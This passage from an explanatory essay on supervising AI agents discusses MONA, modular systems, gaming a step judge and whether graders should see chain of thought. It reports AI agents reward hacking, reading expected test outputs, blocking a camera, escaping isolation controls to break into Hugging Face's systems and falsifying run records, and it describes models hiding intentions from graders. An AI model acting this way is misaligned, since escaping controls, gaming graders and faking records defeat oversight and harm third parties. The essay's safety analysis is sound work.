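MONA agents earn less of the measured reward almost by definition, because they don't optimise the total. They may also miss good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have predicted a poor result, and MONA would have trained the program not to play the move.

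The loss depends on the quality of the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each point onwards. With perfect forecasts of the best possible play, the agent would lose nothing. Real forecasts contain errors, and in the camera experiment the agent needed to plan over more steps when the forecasts were less accurate. However, planning over too many steps led it to block the camera.

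It is unknown how large MONA's drawbacks would be for a research agent. The language-model tasks had only two steps, while a research agent may take dozens, and someone has to produce a forecast for each one. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first improve monitoring for reward hacking. They think MONA could become necessary when systems can deceive any available monitor.

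MONA also does not guarantee good behaviour. It removes an incentive to learn undesirable strategies, but a model may already have learned one before this training starts, or may find one by luck.

### Large models inside each module

The network inside a module is still trained end to end. People can judge the queries that a query writer produces, but not the billions of operations that produced them. Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that every neural network is partly outcome-based in this sense. They propose keeping the opaque parts small, with limited computation and memory between visible steps, so that each has less room for extensive hidden knowledge or plans.

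This answer suited the systems of 2022 better than those of 2026. SeeKeR was small, but a developer today might use a leading commercial model for every stage, and such a model could do a lot of reasoning before it writes a query. If it can send only the query, the narrow interface still limits what it can do with that reasoning. But the loan experiment shows that even a short, ordinary-looking text can carry a hidden signal.

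The same experiment shows how individually acceptable steps can produce an unacceptable result. The rewritten application mentioned no nationality, and rejecting an applicant with doubtful finances is reasonable, but together the two steps discriminated against English applicants. Similarly, a search system might look up someone's gym timetable, then their car, then the nearest car park, and a judge who approved each query separately might never notice that the system was helping a stalker.

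The natural response is to check the whole run as well as its steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI then added monitoring of whole trajectories, among other changes, before restoring limited access. The report doesn't state whether each step had looked safe, so the case supports checking whole runs but doesn't show that step-by-step checks had failed. A developer who uses such a check only to stop bad runs keeps the benefit of process supervision, but rewarding the model for passing it would bring back outcome supervision and the incentive to fool the check.

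### The pressure to train on results

In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems limited to giving advice will lose out to agents that act. An agent is faster because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action, and more capable because it can learn to choose what to read, what to compute and which experiments to run. If he is right, a company that limits its system to what people can check will fall behind one that doesn't.

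Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected this pressure. A team can start with meaningful parts, measure the overall result and adjust every part to improve that result, until the parts no longer make sense on their own. They hoped an advanced process-based system might reject changes that blur the roles of its parts. A commenter on Ought's post doubted that the system's maintainers would add this rule when they could get better results without it.

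The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to be cheaper. A robot arm could use a general vision network and a general movement network, whose makers could spread the cost of training over many products. Mistral's search tools are appealing for a similar reason. Another comment on the post raises the problem of limited human supervision, which may be better used to describe the desired result more carefully than to supervise a complicated process.

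The evidence so far supports part of Gwern's argument. OpenAI and Moonshot AI chose end-to-end training for their research agents and then built broader agents that are further from Drexler's bounded services. But in the Capital One comparison, joint tuning had little advantage. The pressure to train on results is therefore probably weak for simple question answering and stronger for long tasks that nobody knows how to script.

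Companies can also choose to accept delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. OpenAI did this after a serious incident, however, and a company might not accept the same delay for a risk that had not yet caused harm.

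### Gaming the judge

A system can also game the judgement of a single step. In the programming task, the model could read the expected outputs in its own tests and write code that returns them. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the trick needs only one step. Farquhar and colleagues reply that tricks within one step are usually easier to detect, and that developers should make steps small enough to evaluate accurately. But a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a step look more useful to the overseer than it is.

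An incident in July 2026 suggests how far agents may go to satisfy a judge. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a primary driver, because the agents were trying to cheat on their tasks by looking up solutions. It also cites the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers.

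The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of each run to check that they had used the intended method. METR found that the agents therefore researched ways to falsify those records, and succeeded on a small scale. An agent that expects someone to check its process may try to fake the record of it, which is a problem for any safety argument that relies on visible steps.

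OpenAI also found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. The company says this may have contributed to the incident. The finding fits the concern about rewarding results, but neither investigation gave the same tasks to a modular system or to an agent trained only on judged steps, so the incident doesn't show that either would have behaved differently.

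### Which steps a grader should read

If graders reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave its bad intentions out of the text, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who read it to detect cheating. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, its written step-by-step reasoning, during reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for penalising models that try to exploit their test environments.

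OpenAI has not always followed this practice. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed OpenAI's own analysis, graders could read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

Under the recommendation, developers can still reward a search query or a tool call, because these are actions, but they should not reward the reasoning that led to them. The mathematics experiment rewarded such reasoning, as did Zhou and colleagues when they trained a search agent to discuss its results. Hiding the reasoning from the grader gives only partial protection, because rewarding the answer can also change how the same model writes its reasoning.
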